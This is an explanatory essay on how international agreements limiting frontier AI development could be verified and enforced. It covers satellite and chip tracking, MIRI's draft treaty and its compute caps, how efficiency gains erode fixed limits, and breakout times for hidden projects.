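*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper mostly by researchers at RAND, describes six layers of verification. These correspond to the last six rows, except that whistleblowers and interviews are separate layers and inspectors are not a layer. Each layer could in principle detect cheating without the others, so a cheater would have to defeat all six.

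Satellites can detect large AI data centres because these need so much power and cooling. One H100, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a standard unit, draws about as much electricity as an average American home. A site with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much as a small city and needs transmission lines that show up in commercial satellite images. Aluminium smelters need similar lines, so inspectors would have to visit some smelters to rule them out. A site with 1,000 chips may look like any other building.

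Public records give an incomplete picture of where AI chips are and who owns them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has located the buildings that house about 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It identified the owners of 15.7 million chips but not of the other 4.5 million, about a quarter of which are in China. Epoch AI looked only for large sites and used only public sources, so governments could find more. But some chips have also been smuggled. Business Today's *Nvidia chip row effect?* describes a crackdown that President Trump ordered in November 2026 on companies suspected of passing Nvidia chips to China illegally, the third he had authorised that year.

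Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can check what the owner says the chips were used for. A developer would save copies of a model at intervals during training. Inspectors would pick some intervals at random, repeat the calculations and see whether they got the same result. If the developer had falsified 5 per cent of the intervals, checking 60 random intervals would catch at least one false one about 95 per cent of the time. This check can't find work that the developer didn't declare, so inspectors would also use power sensors to see whether the chips had done more work than the declared total. Researchers still have to learn to predict how much power a given job should use, and to recognise data designed to fool the test.

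These checks must not give away the model. Stalin saw inspection itself as a threat, and a government might fear that foreign inspectors would copy its most valuable software. Baker and colleagues suggest that rivals build small computing centres, guarded by both sides, where machines could repeat the calculations and report only whether they matched.

Whistleblowers could expose a secret project without any new technology. If each person on the project has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, a project of 500 people has a 99 per cent chance of exposure within the year, but one with 50 people has a chance of only about 40 per cent. Real staff may be much less likely to report, out of loyalty or fear, since those in the huge Soviet germ weapons programme kept its secrets for well over a decade.

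Baker and colleagues expect that states could eventually trust these methods, but that a determined state could get around the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress. In November 2026, Shih, Song and colleagues, a group of Chinese and Western researchers, wrote in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that the methods vary in maturity and that finding arrangements both countries could accept would take more research and testing. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could provide some practice with verification, though they would not be working for a rival government.

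### A complete draft agreement

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, using ideas from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out a much more detailed draft, with fifteen articles and commentary, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit whose leaders believe that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. The draft would halt progress towards superintelligence until developers could proceed safely, which might take decades.

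The United States and China would form an executive council that acts only when both agree, and a technical body would run the inspections. The main limits would apply to the number of operations used in training.

| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| More than 10²³ operations, if it continues training an existing model | Banned |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | Allowed with approved methods and written consent from American and Chinese inspectors |
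| Up to 10²² operations | Allowed without a report |

The bans apply only to new training, so people could keep using existing models. But companies could no longer train models as large as some they have already built, such as V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can predict at what size a model becomes dangerous.

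Under the draft agreement, any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared site open to inspectors. Countries would have 120 days to find and register all such groups. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory, and factories they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The agreement would also ban research into more efficient training methods and better AI chips, because such research would let people build powerful models with less hardware. To check compliance, officials would interview researchers and keep track of where they work. The paper estimates that the leading companies employ around 5,000 such researchers.

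If one country suspected another of hiding a site, the council could order an inspection, and the suspected country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. Penalties would begin with extra monitoring, economic sanctions and the surrender of hardware. As a last resort, any member could sabotage, seize or bomb the facilities, and the others would agree not to treat this as aggression. A country could withdraw with a year's notice, but only after giving up or disabling its large chip clusters, and it could still face attack if it tried to build superintelligence after leaving.

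### Objections to the draft

The inspection rules have a serious weakness, because the council consists of the United States and China and acts by consensus, so each could block an inspection of its own sites. The Soviet Union had the same protection under the Biological Weapons Convention. The weakness matters less because each country would still use its own spies and satellites, and the parties could treat a refusal as a sign of guilt, as governments do in nuclear inspections.

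The penalties would work better against a small country than against China or the United States. Bombing a Chinese or American data centre would risk nuclear war, which is the objection to Hendrycks's plan for deterrence by sabotage. Scher and colleagues mention that the two countries could instead install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's chips, but they left this out of their draft. The switches would create a new danger, because a government could use them in an unrelated crisis. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties' approval before anyone can use tools of this kind.

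A group small enough to escape inspection could also break the limit on further training of existing models, since sixteen H100s can perform 10²³ operations in about 73 days. Lowering the chip limit to eight would only double that time.

Some people who share the fear of superintelligence think a halt goes too far. They would let development continue slowly under international control, so that more capable but still controllable AI systems could help with safety research. They also doubt that governments would maintain a halt for thirty years. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be neither controllable nor able to solve the problem, so relying on them would be an irresponsible gamble. But their proposed ban on research could also hold back safety work, since researchers often learn most from the newest models. Whether a halt is better than slow development depends on how difficult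 it is to make AI safe, which nobody knows.

The authors admit that the agreement would also mean forgoing useful AI, giving up the American lead, risking leaks of secrets and creating monitoring systems that an authoritarian government could abuse. They argue that the present course is worse on this last point, because superintelligence built by a company might leave one to ten people in control of it.

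They also accept that governments are not ready to sign the agreement, and propose working up to it in stages. The early stages include joint declarations, a promise not to strike first with AI cyberattacks on essential services, secure communication channels and notice of large training runs. Washington and Beijing have barely begun this process. In mid-November 2026, VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported that their system for warning each other of AI incidents was not yet working.

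### How a fixed limit wears away

A limit on training operations gets weaker every year, because developers find ways to get the same capability from fewer operations. If an agreement capped training at 10²⁶ operations and efficiency tripled every year, a model trained at the cap two years later would be as capable as one that needs 9 × 10²⁶ operations today. If efficiency rose sixfold every year, it would match one that needs 3.6 × 10²⁷ operations today.

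To hold capability steady, the parties would have to lower the cap, and smaller hidden sites would then become dangerous. By the draft's figures, 10,000 H100s can perform 10²⁶ operations in about 117 days.

| After two years | Efficiency triples each year | Efficiency rises sixfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| Cap needed to hold capability steady | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| H100s able to reach that cap in 117 days | About 1,100 | About 280 |

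Satellites can reliably find a site with 10,000 chips but not one with 1,100, so after two years the checks would depend on sales records, inspections and informers. If the faster rate is right, the secret project might be small enough to have few informers.

The tripling comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which found that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months, with a margin of error from five to fourteen months. That range corresponds to gains of between 1.8 and 5.3 times a year, or between about 3 and 28 times over two years. The sixfold rate lies just outside it but is possible, because single discoveries can bring sudden jumps. The study estimated that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven. AI systems that help with research could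 raise the rate, while a ban on efficiency research would lower it if people obeyed.

The study measured performance at predicting text, which may not improve at the same rate as dangerous abilities. A cap lowered on a fixed schedule would therefore probably be too strict or too loose. Under the draft, the technical body would test the models that countries are still allowed to train and could change the limits immediately. Each change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. This is a sensible approach, provided the two governments agree on what the tests show.

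### Newcomers and states outside

An agreement among the leaders also gives everyone else time to catch up. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped, the next country might need a couple of years.

A newcomer could save time by starting from an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average, judging by test scores. Amodei estimated that American developers led Chinese developers, who publish many of the strongest open-weight models, by at most six to twelve months. These estimates measure different things, and neither shows how the gap would change if the leaders stopped. By either estimate, a newcomer could start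 from a model less than about a year behind the leaders. No agreement can recall copies that people have already downloaded, so the draft limits further training of existing models.

If superintelligence built anywhere would endanger the whole world, one state outside the agreement could undo everyone else's restraint. That state would also have more to gain from racing, because its strongest competitors would have stopped. MIRI argues that an agreement can work without every country, as long as its members control advanced chips, chip factories and access to cloud computing. MIRI's draft agreement would deny chips to countries that stay out and let members buy them under supervision. These terms resemble the trade restrictions that drew countries into the Montreal Protocol.

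The comparison with CFCs has limits. A country that kept using CFCs caused a small part of the damage to the ozone layer, but a single AI project might cause the whole catastrophe. A country could also stockpile chips before the agreement began. And the restrictions would work only if both the United States and China joined, because China has its own growing chip industry and the United States and its allies control most of the rest.

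Current cooperation on chips does not include China. The ten countries that signed the November declaration on supply chains promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology. VOA reported that China's foreign ministry, asked about the declaration, objected to closed and exclusive groupings. The signatories could use the same methods to keep chips from a country outside an AI agreement, but for now they are using them against China, which the agreement would need to include.

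### How long a cheater would need

In arms control, breakout time is how long a cheat would need to get what an agreement forbids. The table shows how long different numbers of H100s would take to reach two limits. The times for 10²⁴ come from Scher and colleagues, and those for 10²⁶ are a hundred times longer.

| H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
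| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100 | 117 days | 32 years |
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years |

Inspectors have to find a hidden site, and governments have to respond, before the site can break the limit. If each step takes 30 days, inspectors must find every site that could break the limit in less than 60 days. With a limit of 10²⁴, that means any site with more than about 195 chips, and with a limit of 10²⁶, any site with more than about 19,500. Satellites might be enough for the looser limit, but the stricter one would require searches of ordinary buildings. If finding a site and responding took half as long, inspectors could safely miss sites twice as big.

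Known data centres need closer supervision than hidden ones because they have so many chips. A site with 100,000 chips could break the draft's limit in an afternoon, but under the draft an accused country would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. Only inspectors on site with the power to switch off the chips could respond in time.

A country that broke a limit would still need time to gain a decisive advantage. If that advantage required 10²⁸ operations, 100,000 hidden chips would take more than three years and a million would take about 117 days. Nobody knows the real figure, or whether there is one. The cheater's lead would also depend on how quickly its rivals could restart. If they detected the project after six months and needed three more to resume their own work, the cheater would be about nine months ahead. Scher and colleagues note that destroying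 all AI chips and the means of making them might stretch breakout time to a decade or more. Their proposal keeps the chips so that people can go on using existing AI. This also lets honest countries restart quickly, but it makes it easy for them to leave the agreement.

How much a nine-month lead matters depends on how fast AI systems can improve themselves. If progress stays gradual, rivals could catch up, and governments could accept looser checks. If an intelligence explosion is possible, a few months might be decisive, and an agreement would need continuous inspection of every large site before rivals could trust each other.
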